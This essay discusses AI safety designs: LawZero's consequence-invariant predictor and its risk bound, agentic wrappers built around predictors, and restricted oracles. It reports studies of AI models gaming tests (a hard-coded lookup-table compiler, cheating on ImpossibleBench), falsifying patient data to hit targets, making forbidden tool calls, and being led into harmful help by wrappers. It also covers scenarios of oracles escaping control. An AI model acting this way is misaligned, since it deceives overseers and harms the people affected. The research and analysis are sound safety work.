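Consequence-invariant training bars every signal that depends on the effects of releasing the predictor's answers. This rules out choosing checkpoints by their later results, using users' ratings, and rewarding forecasts for helping the hospital. When training simulates the effects of releasing an answer, it must not pass corrections back through that answer to the predictor.

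The predictor may still learn about consequences. For example, developers can train it to estimate what would happen if the code released an answer of 0.3.

Bengio and colleagues say that outcomes after deployment must not shape the selection of future predictors. Companies may find this rule hard to follow, because one developer can't enforce it across a market. Suppose hospitals using one predictor do badly and drop it, and its developer goes out of business while a rival prospers. The hospitals' outcomes have then determined which predictor survives, even though neither firm's training code refers to those outcomes.

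They also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Training is consequence-invariant if it would update the predictor in the same way under every swap of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged.

In the example, a counter moves one step left or right along a line. The predicted probability that it will move right sets the actual probability, within limits of 25% and 75%. Left and right are mirror images, so if an invariant predictor pushes the counter toward +5 on one side of zero, it must push equally hard toward −5 on the other. It therefore can't bring the counter to +5 from every starting point, but it could bring it to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

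Treating patients and striking them off the list have different causes and probabilities, so nobody can simply swap them. The mathematical condition may therefore protect a hospital less than it protects the counter. Bengio and colleagues say the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, and they leave that question open.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling answers

The 2025 design could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI didn't exist or had no influence. The 2026 predictor instead treats a released answer as a cause of later events. The code looks for a self-consistent answer *q*, one that satisfies

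*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

Here *Q* is the predictor's estimate for the statement *y* in the context *x*. "Do" marks an action that sets the answer, not evidence about what the answer was.

For the founder whose investors read her forecast, both 0.1 and 0.9 satisfy the equation. The code chooses between them by explicit rules, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. The rules may also use measures from the fixed data.

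These rules can fail to settle the matter. In the counter example, every forecast from 25% to 75% satisfies the equation exactly. If the code always announces 75%, the counter will on average be 50 steps to the right after 100 moves, and if it always announces 25%, the counter will be 50 steps to the left. Unless one of these results is on the list of harms, the designers have to add a preference of their own, which brings back a choice by outcome. (Heitzig's set-valued oracle would report a range instead.)

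An auditor can read the rule without knowing whether the estimates it uses are right. Suppose announcing 0.1 and announcing 0.9 would be about equally harmful, but the predictor slightly overestimates the harm from 0.9. The code then announces 0.1, so a small error greatly reduces the founder's chance of success.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training only approximates the Bayesian posterior, so it might stop at a dangerous predictor even if a perfectly honest one would be safe. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the predictor serving as its own guardrail, would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. The probabilities come from the posterior, so "dangerous" means dangerous according to the best available evidence.

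They group predictors into narrow bands by loss, a measure of how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior overall. Two quantities then matter:

- *R*shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
- *C*bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band.

The main theorem is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*bad × *R*shell

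In the proof, the dangerous share of each band is at most *R*shell before training, and training multiplies that share by at most *C*bad. The share after training is therefore at most *C*bad × *R*shell. The overall probability is an average across bands, so it can't exceed that limit.

Suppose at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand. The bound is then 10³ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. But if training can multiply the share by a billion, which is 1/*R*shell, the bound is 1, and the theorem provides no assurance because every probability is at most 1. The theorem requires only that *C*bad be finite, but its value as a safety guarantee depends on how small *C*bad is.

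Training always makes some extremely rare predictors common, because hardly any random network is accurate. Bengio and colleagues set that effect aside by comparing predictors within the same band, which have about the same loss, and ask whether training favors the dangerous ones among them.

#### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Bengio and colleagues expect *R*shell to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it has to approve about 100 harmful replies to each. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that these figures are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

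They also give a geometric argument. A predictor's errors form an arrow with one coordinate for each question, and the arrow's length represents the loss. Suppose there are a million questions, of which 1,000 are critical to safety. If the arrow points in a random direction, the critical questions account for 0.1% of its squared length on average. If the predictor is dangerous only when they account for at least 1%, their formula puts the share of dangerous directions below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

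A real network's errors are unlikely to point in random directions, because one internal feature can affect many answers. Suppose one predictor in 10,000 treats calm language as a sign that a user is safe. That mistake alone could make it approve all 10,000 harmful replies. The share of dangerous predictors would then be at least 10⁻⁴, and training would only have to multiply it by 10,000 to make the bound useless. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors vary widely with little change in loss. I think this is the weakest part of the argument for the bound.

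#### How much could training favor them?

The argument for a small *C*bad is that no training signal refers to consequences, so training could favor dangerous predictors only by accident, for instance if a feature it rewards for other reasons happened to be more common among them.

Multiplying a share by a billion takes about 30 doublings. Training adjusts a network very many times, so if *R*shell were 10⁻⁹, a slight accidental correlation that persisted through training could be enough to offset it. If *R*shell were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, offsetting it would take more than 66,000 doublings. The bound is therefore much more convincing if dangerous predictors are as rare as the independence calculation suggests than if a shared blind spot can produce them.

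### What is proved and what is assumed

The safety case combines proofs with informal arguments and assumptions that only experiments can check.

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the model |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most *C*bad × *R*shell | Proved, given a limit on how far training enriches the dangerous share |
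| Errors pointing in random directions are very rarely dangerous | Proved for an idealized geometry |
| Real dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued |
| Training does not greatly favor dangerous predictors | Argued |
| Facts usually explain people's claims better than other claims do | Argued, with tests proposed |
| The predictor understands factual questions in fields where its data are mostly claims | Argued, with tests proposed |
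| The prior and the data collection are neutral | Assumed |
| An honest predictor behind the guardrail keeps total risk within the limit | Assumed, to be checked for each deployment |

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the limit on enrichment. As computing power grows without limit, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its risk approaches that of a perfectly honest predictor. This result doesn't require *C*bad, but it gives no guarantee for a predictor trained with finite computing power.

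LawZero's announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor, although LawZero is already working on such agents. The paper also leaves open whether the dataset contains enough information to recognize the relevant hazards.

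These exclusions matter in the hospital example. If the director asks how likely it is that removing patients from the waiting list for missing a phone call would shorten the recorded wait, 97% may be an honest and accurate answer. Unless the list of harms covers this scheme, the code will release the answer, and the result won't count as a failure of the predictor under the theorem. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one layer of protection alongside checks on the whole system.

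Another gap is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what its internal calculations represent as true. The Explainer helps by writing out reasons that contribute to the final probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could still contain beliefs that never appear in words, or even an internal optimizer that gives coherent explanations while distorting safety estimates. They reply that a dangerous optimizer would have to either show up in the explanations or distort many estimates in a coordinated way. Their argument about the second case depends again on the bound, which has two unknown quantities.

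In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. That is more reassuring when a scientist is reading its confident answers than when it is used as a guardrail, because a guardrail can fail by not reporting a danger.

### Objections to the design

One commenter on a forum summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought that Bengio's team drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a player, with no change to the model, as soon as someone uses its classifications to choose moves.

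A respondent defended the approach by arguing that the risk is a matter of degree, but stressed that the paper represented Bengio's views and not the respondent's own. On this argument, training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, measures them over long periods and connects the system closely to the world. Training a system for years on a company's share price is near the high-risk end, and training it on its outputs alone is near the low-risk end. This seems a good answer to how goals arise in training, but it doesn't address the chess example, in which someone adds the agency afterwards.

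The same commenter argued that a superintelligent system could choose among several world models that all fit the data and give consistent answers. In the 2026 design, the posterior must average over such models instead of choosing one. If two equally probable models give 10% and 90%, the correct answer is 50%, and a predictor that reports 10% incurs a loss. Training must also include a minimum share of questions about harm, so a predictor is penalized if it neglects them all. An imperfect predictor could still favor one model on questions that training rarely covers.

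The commenter also warned that errors in a world model could act like persistent goals, even without hidden intentions. LawZero's predictor can't store a plan because it keeps no memory between questions. But the same network answers every question, so it can make the same mistake each time, as it does with calm users.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the older objection that an AI asked how to cure cancer might answer with a plan that includes building an agent to do it. The 2026 predictor gives probabilities for statements, so a user or another program has to supply the plan. The guardrail can then withhold an estimate if releasing it looks too dangerous. This design keeps the search for plans outside the predictor, but it doesn't make the plans safe.

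The same essayist doubts that a system can learn what causes what without acting. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The essayist answered that a system relying on people's descriptions would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

I think this objection is too strong, because a system can learn from experiments that other people have run. A randomized trial of text reminders shows their effect whether or not the predictor chose the patients. The objection is stronger where nobody has run the right experiment. An honest predictor should then remain uncertain, and somebody has to decide what to test. The 2025 paper proposed using the predictor's probabilities to design experiments.

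The essay's last concern is that training on human text would bring back the human characters that LawZero wants to avoid. The proposed answer is contextualization, which depends on sorting the records correctly. If the software enters the hospital's recorded wait as a direct measurement of how long patients waited, and the hospital has been removing patients from its waiting list, the predictor will learn a false figure as fact. The design tries to prevent this by treating most ordinary sources as claims rather than facts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that training an honest system requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data, but those two changes include most of the unfinished work.

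### Tests and prototypes

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests. Researchers could ask pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or somebody's claim about it, then check that the predictor treats them differently. They could also translate or reword factual questions and see whether the answers stay the same.

To test the bound, researchers could search for dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*shell is small, but finding none would prove little. To be 95% confident that fewer than one predictor in a billion is dangerous, they would need about three billion independent samples, none of them dangerous. They also couldn't sample the low-loss bands by generating random networks, because hardly any would be accurate enough. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics for estimating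 how common such rare cases are. For *C*bad, researchers could check whether anything visible to the training process, such as the size of its adjustments, predicts which networks are dangerous.

The research list that LawZero published online in late November 2026 includes one experimental paper, which tested ordinary language models and not LawZero's predictor. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters while they processed one sentence. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish random noise from dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network during training. A model might therefore be able to recognize when it is in training, which a deceptive model would need to do. The list is incomplete, since it omits the July safety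 case.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 10, 2026). The predictor will first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions that it estimates are too likely to cause harm.

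## What happens when a non-agentic model runs inside a program that acts?

Programmers could also use a predictor like LawZero's to choose actions instead of blocking them. An agentic wrapper, also called a scaffold or harness, is software that calls a model repeatedly, selects among its outputs and acts on them. The wrapper can recreate outcome-directed search even if the model only gives honest answers.

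### A loop made of honest answers

Suppose the hospital connects a predictor to its booking system through a short program that repeats five steps:

1. A language model proposes a batch of plans for cutting waits.
2. The program asks the predictor how likely each plan is to bring the recorded wait below ten weeks, and how likely it is to break a hospital rule.
3. The program deletes every plan with more than a 5% risk of breaking a rule.
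4. It carries out the remaining plan with the best chance of success.
5. It records what happened, gives the record to the language model and starts again.

The predictor follows the reporting rule and never compares plans, but step 4 is an outcome rule, so the program as a whole behaves like an agent. If the hospital forbids striking off patients who miss a phone call, step 3 deletes that plan and step 4 moves on to the letter scheme. The program can go through far more schemes than a director could by asking about them one at a time, and it has no way to notice that one of them is appalling.

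### How hard the program searches

Suppose one candidate plan in 1,000 is a loophole that breaks a rule and outscores every legitimate plan, and the predictor's check misses 5% of these loopholes at random.

| Candidates | Expected loopholes | Expected loopholes that pass the check | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 39% |
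| 100,000 | 100 | 5 | 99% |

Whenever any loopholes pass the predictor's screening, the program carries one out, because loopholes outscore all other candidates. The predictor is equally honest and accurate in every row. To make a search of 100,000 candidates as safe as a search of 100, the predictor's miss rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.005%. Testing the predictor therefore can't establish whether the program is safe unless the testers also know how many candidates it will screen.

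If the predictor's errors are random and each query gives a fresh result, the program can query twice and reject any plan that fails either time. Only 0.25% of loopholes then pass, and the expected number among 100,000 candidates falls from five to 0.25. But a program that resubmits rejected plans loses this advantage, because a loophole that gets 20 separate tries will pass at least once 64% of the time.

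Systematic errors are harder to fix. Suppose the predictor always misses the same 5% of loopholes, perhaps those that describe removing patients from the list as "validating the waiting list". About five loopholes still pass among 100,000 candidates, and a second query doesn't catch them. The loop can also make the problem worse, because step 5 gives the language model examples of plans that passed and succeeded. If half the loopholes in the next batch use that phrase, about 50 will pass.

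A predictor that detected every breach would block every rule-breaking plan, however many the program generated. The program could still choose a scheme that no rule covers, such as moving patients to the "awaiting assessment" list, and the predictor would correctly report that it breaks no rule. A predictor can also be accurate without being certain. If it correctly gives each of 100 plans an independent 4% risk of breaking a rule, all of them fall below the 5% threshold and are allowed, but the chance that at least one breaks a rule is 98%.

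*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on models that control robots, with a checker choosing among candidate actions. Across 60 cases, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 75 cut violations of the tasks' constraints from 10.3% to 4.5% when the checker was perfect, but only to 9.1% on average when it was flawed. But in one group of tasks, chosen because the problem was pronounced there, violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75.

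A wrapper can also stop sampling early. Yano and colleagues derived a test that uses only the scores to estimate when more sampling is likely to make the results worse. They designed it for cases where right and wrong answers form separate clusters of scores, so it may not work elsewhere.

### A search that discarded a real compiler

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) recorded a wrapper program rejecting honest work in favor of a loophole. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with some tests visible to the agents and others hidden. The wrapper program repeatedly called the agent, scored each version of the code on the visible tests and chose which version to develop further.

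One task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. At one point in the search, the agent produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines and wrote code to look them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The outer program selected it because its visible score was higher.

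Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but failed when a hidden test combined them. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and the worst gaps often grew. Better tests helped on only some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

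The model inside this wrapper was already an agent, so the experiment doesn't isolate what a wrapper adds to a pure predictor. But the final choice between the two compilers didn't require an agent because the outer program only compared two scores.

### An answer that is itself a program

A person can also get an agent from a text model without intending to. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay from the LessWrong debate, describes a hypothetical, highly capable model that only continues text. It has no memory between calls, no wants and no plans longer than about ten seconds of human thought.

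The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that would query the model for ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code. The model only needs to recognize that language models can write such code and that running it would probably produce a lot of paperclips, so it could write the script without having a goal of becoming an agent.

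The essay then considers what might happen if the user ran the script. It might crash, or place a large number of orders. In the worst case, one call to the model might identify poor coordination among all these programs and produce code to fix it. Later calls could improve that code, spread it across the company's computers and shut down the less organized copies. The optimization would then be happening in the programs around the model, while the model itself would be no more intelligent than before.

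In the main story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. The essay adds that if the user forbade the model to call itself, the model might suggest a script that calls a different model, an example of a nearest unblocked strategy. It concludes that being extremely good at general tasks makes dangerous options available, and that an agent "merely actualizes this danger".

The first half of the story is convincing, because a script that calls a model is a natural answer to a request for something more effective. The later stages are much more speculative, because many fragile programs would have to work one after another. The essay also concedes that oracles have an advantage, since a user can easily decline to run the script. Declining might be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run it.

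### Does a good plan have to contain a reasoner?

Another argument from the same debate is that oracles asked for ambitious plans will recommend agents, because the world is too uncertain for plans without them. A plan with 20 decision points and three possible results at each would need instructions for about 3.5 billion sequences of events, more than anyone could write down. Surprising results also often require rethinking the problem. A shorter plan could include the instruction "look at the results and work out what to do", but only something that can reason could follow it.

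In chess, for example, an oracle can't list moves before a game that will reliably beat a strong player, because the right moves depend on the opponent's replies. Some participants thought a superb book of chess principles might be enough. Others answered that applying the principles still takes calculation during the game, so the player using the book would have to do the reasoning.

On this argument, an oracle asked for an ambitious plan will do one of four things: find no plan, run out of time or memory, recommend running a reasoning program, or ask to see each result and supply only the next action. If it recommends a reasoning program, someone has to make that program safe, which is the problem the oracle was supposed to avoid. If it supplies one action at a time, its users act as the wrapper, carrying out each action and reporting the result.

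The argument applies only to plans that depend on many unpredictable results. Its proponent acknowledged that even a cure for cancer might require only a huge amount of fast trial and error. The reasoner can also be a person. For example, a plan for Friday surgery might leave the theater manager to decide which sessions to drop if too few anesthetists volunteer. A person can make that kind of decision once a week, but not thousands of times a minute.

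### Does acting on an oracle's answers make it an agent?

Some critics go further and argue that an oracle is either useless, because nobody acts on its answers, or as much of an agent as any other system. One reply is that agents are worrying because they adjust their outputs to reach the same outcome however people respond. Suppose the director resolves to do the opposite of whatever the system seems to recommend. An agent pursuing short recorded waits would reverse its advice. A predictor asked about the phone call scheme would still report 97%, because the director's contrary habits have no bearing on whether the scheme would work. (This sets aside forecasts that affect their own truth.)

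The reply seems right about the predictor, but by the same test, the hospital's five-step program is an agent, because when a plan is blocked, it finds another way to get short recorded waits. The commenter who made the reply also accepted that a feedback loop around an oracle could easily produce dangerous agency. If the agency is in the wrapper, the hospital can remove it without retraining the predictor, by deleting step 4 and showing the plans to a manager.

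Drexler proposed deliberately building advanced AI from such parts. In his model, comprehensive AI services, general intelligence is a property of a flexible collection of services, and agents are one kind of product among many. The services can include AI research. The hospital might use one service to forecast staffing, another to draft timetables and another to check them against the rules. Each would do a limited task and stop, and managers would decide how to combine the results.

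Bounded jobs allow smaller searches, which reduces the danger in the earlier example. With 100 candidates per decision, the chance of choosing a loophole is about 0.5%. However, a hospital making 1,000 such decisions a year would screen 100,000 candidates and choose a loophole about five times. The main benefit is that each loophole would affect only one limited job, and managers could change the system after noticing the first.

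The weak point is whatever connects the services. If a program passes results between them and carries out the best plan, it has rebuilt the loop, even if each service does only its own job. Checking each step may not reveal this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that kept trying when blocked, where earlier models had stopped, and warns that individually acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable outcome.

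### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Tests of a model in conversation may not predict what it will do with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request had one version for ordinary chat and another for a model that could call tools, such as a tool for retrieving patient records. Between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests that a model refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call when it had tools.

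The wrapper in this experiment had no planning or memory, so access to tools was enough to produce the difference. Part of the difference may come from wording, because the tool versions named the tools explicitly. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the instructions cut the rate from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

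A model can refuse a request and act on it in the same exchange. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six frontier models they tested sometimes attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their final text. With safety reminders, 219 such cases remained. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of private information, but the models attempted the calls just as often.

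The choice of wrapper can matter a great deal. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first on their own and then inside five wrappers built for scientific work. They tried each request three times and counted it if any response gave harmful help. The table gives the change, in percentage points, when they added the wrapper and stated the requests plainly:

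| Wrapper | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of the requests on its own and on 72% inside DrugAgent. Two other wrappers had almost no effect on GPT-5.2, and none of the wrappers raised the rate for GPT-6-Luna. Each request accounts for two percentage points, so the smallest changes mean little. Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the wrappers caused the increases.

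Other studies found smaller effects. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that letting models retrieve outside information lowered their refusal rates, and that safety instructions usually reversed only part of the drop.

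These studies measure whether a model goes along with a harmful request, not whether it finds a loophole in a harmless one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) came closer to measuring the second by giving models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so that models could pass only by cheating. On tasks involving real software projects, a wrapper with more tools increased both legitimate success and cheating. The effect was less consistent on short problems, although most models cheated more on those too. Letting models see their failed tests and resubmit raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

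Repetition also gives a model time to discover a loophole. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of games containing a planted flaw and remembered the earlier games. Three models often needed several games to find the flaw, but after exploiting it once, they almost always exploited it again. Two other models never exploited it.

Replacing one agentic wrapper with another may make little difference, though. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offered agents optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, then moved two models from their usual wrappers to a shared one. The average shortcut rate rose 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and fell 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither change was statistically significant. Since all the wrappers let the models act, this comparison can't show what would happen without one.

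*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that break rules as agents can recognize the violations when asked. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Another 25 had a test result just above the cutoff. Minimax-M2.7 treated these results as probable data entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them with lower values.

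Across 40 scenarios with targets like this, the rate of deliberate violations among 12 models ranged from 0% of runs (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20). Li and colleagues then had each model judge its own runs, and the 11 models with violations flagged between 61% and 96% of them as unethical. A wrapper could therefore check runs with a separate call to the same model, but even with a full record of each run, that check would have missed between 4% and 39% of the violations. The 5% miss rate in the hospital example is near the low end of this range.

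Wrappers can also give a model an alternative to cheating. Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for human review when they found an error in it. This cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

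## Do narrow or checkable answers leave room for loopholes?

A program that screens 100,000 plans can find loopholes because a plan can contain almost anything. Some designs still search, but can return only answers from a short list or answers that a machine can check. Other systems only predict one kind of thing, such as the path of a storm.

### A fixed list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answer from a list that people have already checked. It still maximizes a reward, but it can't send a message that would get people to release it, because no such message is on the list.

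Suppose the hospital director lists 16 acceptable schemes and asks which will shorten waits the most. The oracle searches over outcomes and names the scheme with the highest expected reward. If the director crosses it out, the oracle names the next best, as the courier firm's program moved from School Lane to Church Lane. But the director has already accepted this replacement, because it is also on the list.

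This protection depends on the options on the list being safe. A director can check 16 short proposals carefully. But if the list contains 16 complete surgical timetables, one may be harmful in a way nobody noticed, and the oracle will choose it if it scores best.

For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only answers shorter than that. Nobody knows that length, so cautious developers would have to set the limit very low.

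### How bits add up

An answer chosen from a list of *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick out one option. With 16 options, each answer carries at most 4 bits, because 2⁴ = 16. A text of 1,000 letters could carry up to about 4,700 bits.

If an oracle answers *m* questions, each with *n* possible answers, it can produce *n*ᵐ sequences of answers, which carry up to *m* × log₂ *n* bits. A hospital that asks one question a week with 16 possible answers receives up to 208 bits in a year. An oracle that maximized its total reward could spread a harmful scheme over many answers, each harmless alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require it to maximize only the reward for its next answer.

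Splitting a question among several oracles doesn't necessarily make the answer safe. In one example, developers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is one of 32 messages they consider safe, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. In a hospital, for example, closing either of two wards for repairs might be safe, while closing both would leave patients with nowhere to go.

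If developers split a question between two oracles and can verify the first half of the answer on its own, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before running the second. If they can verify only the combined answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message and gain when people act on it. The design works best for questions that people can break into small parts and check one at a time.

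The count of bits must also include everything else the oracle controls. If it can choose which minute of an hour to answer in, the timing can carry as many as 5.9 extra bits, more than the answer itself. The hospital can remove those extra bits by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

### Questions whose best answer stays the same

People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the oracle could still choose a forecast that makes itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that

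arg max over *o* in *L* of E[*R*(*o*) | the oracle stays silent] = arg max over *o* in *L* of E[*R*(*o*)]

Here *L* is the list and *R*(*o*) is the reward for the answer *o*. The left side gives the answer that would score best if nobody heard it, and the right side gives the answer that scores best when people hear it. When the two match, the oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle.

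"Which of these 16 towns will get the most rain tomorrow?" meets the condition because the answer doesn't affect the rain. A question can also meet it when the answer has some influence. Suppose investors ask which of three companies' shares will do best this week, and the oracle earns a reward of 1 if it is right. These figures are invented:

| Company | Chance of doing best if the oracle is silent | Chance if named, few investors listening | Chance if named, many investors listening |
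|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| Supermarket chain | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| Tiny mining firm | 20% | 25% | 80% |

If few investors listen to the oracle, the bank is the best answer whether or not the oracle speaks, so the condition holds. If many listen, the oracle does best by naming the mining firm, because the firm's price jumps when they all buy its few shares. The condition then fails, and the oracle is choosing the winner instead of predicting it. In both cases, the answer carries less than 2 bits of information.

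Some questions, such as which research project deserves funding, have no answer that anyone can look up later. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice alongside a randomly chosen project, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. They allow the comparison to be entirely subjective. That brings back some of the trouble with approval training, because the oracle gains by choosing whatever will impress the judges. But it can't write a persuasive case for its choice, because it can only answer by picking one project from a list.

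### Can a few chosen bits do harm?

Participants in one forum debate disagreed about how much harm a single bit could do. One imagined an oracle that writes a plan to cure cancer, including software that needs a database. Two common databases would work equally well, but one has a history of insecure default settings. The oracle picks that one, and the weakness later lets it escape. Reviewers see nothing wrong because the choice is reasonable and the stated reasons are true.

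Another participant replied that this oracle had used much more than one bit. One bit lets an oracle choose between two complete plans, but not pick out the one decision in a plan that matters and change it. If a plan has 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and the oracle may reverse any one of them, or none, it is choosing among 1,001 plans, which takes about 10 bits.

The reply is right about the counting, but the critic also argued that unsafe plans are common, and that this makes even weak selection dangerous. Suppose the oracle chooses among plans drawn at random:

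| Share of plans that are harmful | Chance that at least one of 2 plans is harmful | Chance that at least one of 16 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 16 in a million |
| 30% | 51% | 99.7% |

The dispute depends mostly on how common harmful plans are, and the participants had no measurements of that. A hostile oracle can do little with 4 bits if harm requires a rare and intricate flaw, but 4 bits are almost always enough if nearly a third of ordinary plans would cause harm.

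The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure the consequences of acting on it. A one-bit answer can decide whether a hospital closes its emergency department. Restricting a system to a short list of answers limits the damage only if acting on any of them would be acceptable.

### An oracle that only proves theorems

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes this narrowing of the output to its limit. The name refers to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, whose axioms are the standard foundation for most of mathematics. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice keeps restricting an oracle to make it safe, and Bob keeps finding problems.

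Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions, then seals it in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link. Bob worries that it could affect the radio waves through the currents in its circuits. Alice runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware or about people. Bob replies that it could deduce a lot from its own code. Alice limits its answers to a few bits and proposes asking which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob says a hostile oracle could pick the policy that helps a future hostile AI.

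Finally, Alice has the oracle write proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A verifier checks each proof and outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless.

The design leaves very little room for a loophole. A clever but invalid argument gets a 0, and nobody reads the proofs, so they can't persuade anyone. If the verifier works, a 1 means the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of the oracle's goals. A 0 is less informative, because the theorem may be unprovable or too hard for the oracle, or the oracle may have withheld a proof. One commenter pointed out that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble.

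In Arbital's example, Alice suggests asking an oracle about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He says his institute spends most of its time thinking up theorems, so a machine for proving them would have put it perhaps a month ahead. If the oracle also suggested which theorems to prove, it would have many ways to influence the design of future AI. Arbital concludes that people should say exactly how they would use a restricted AI to save the world, because the details often show that it is either unsafe or useless.

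### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), it came without a readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

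The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Experts therefore accepted the theorem before anyone understood the argument, which is close to what Alice had in mind.

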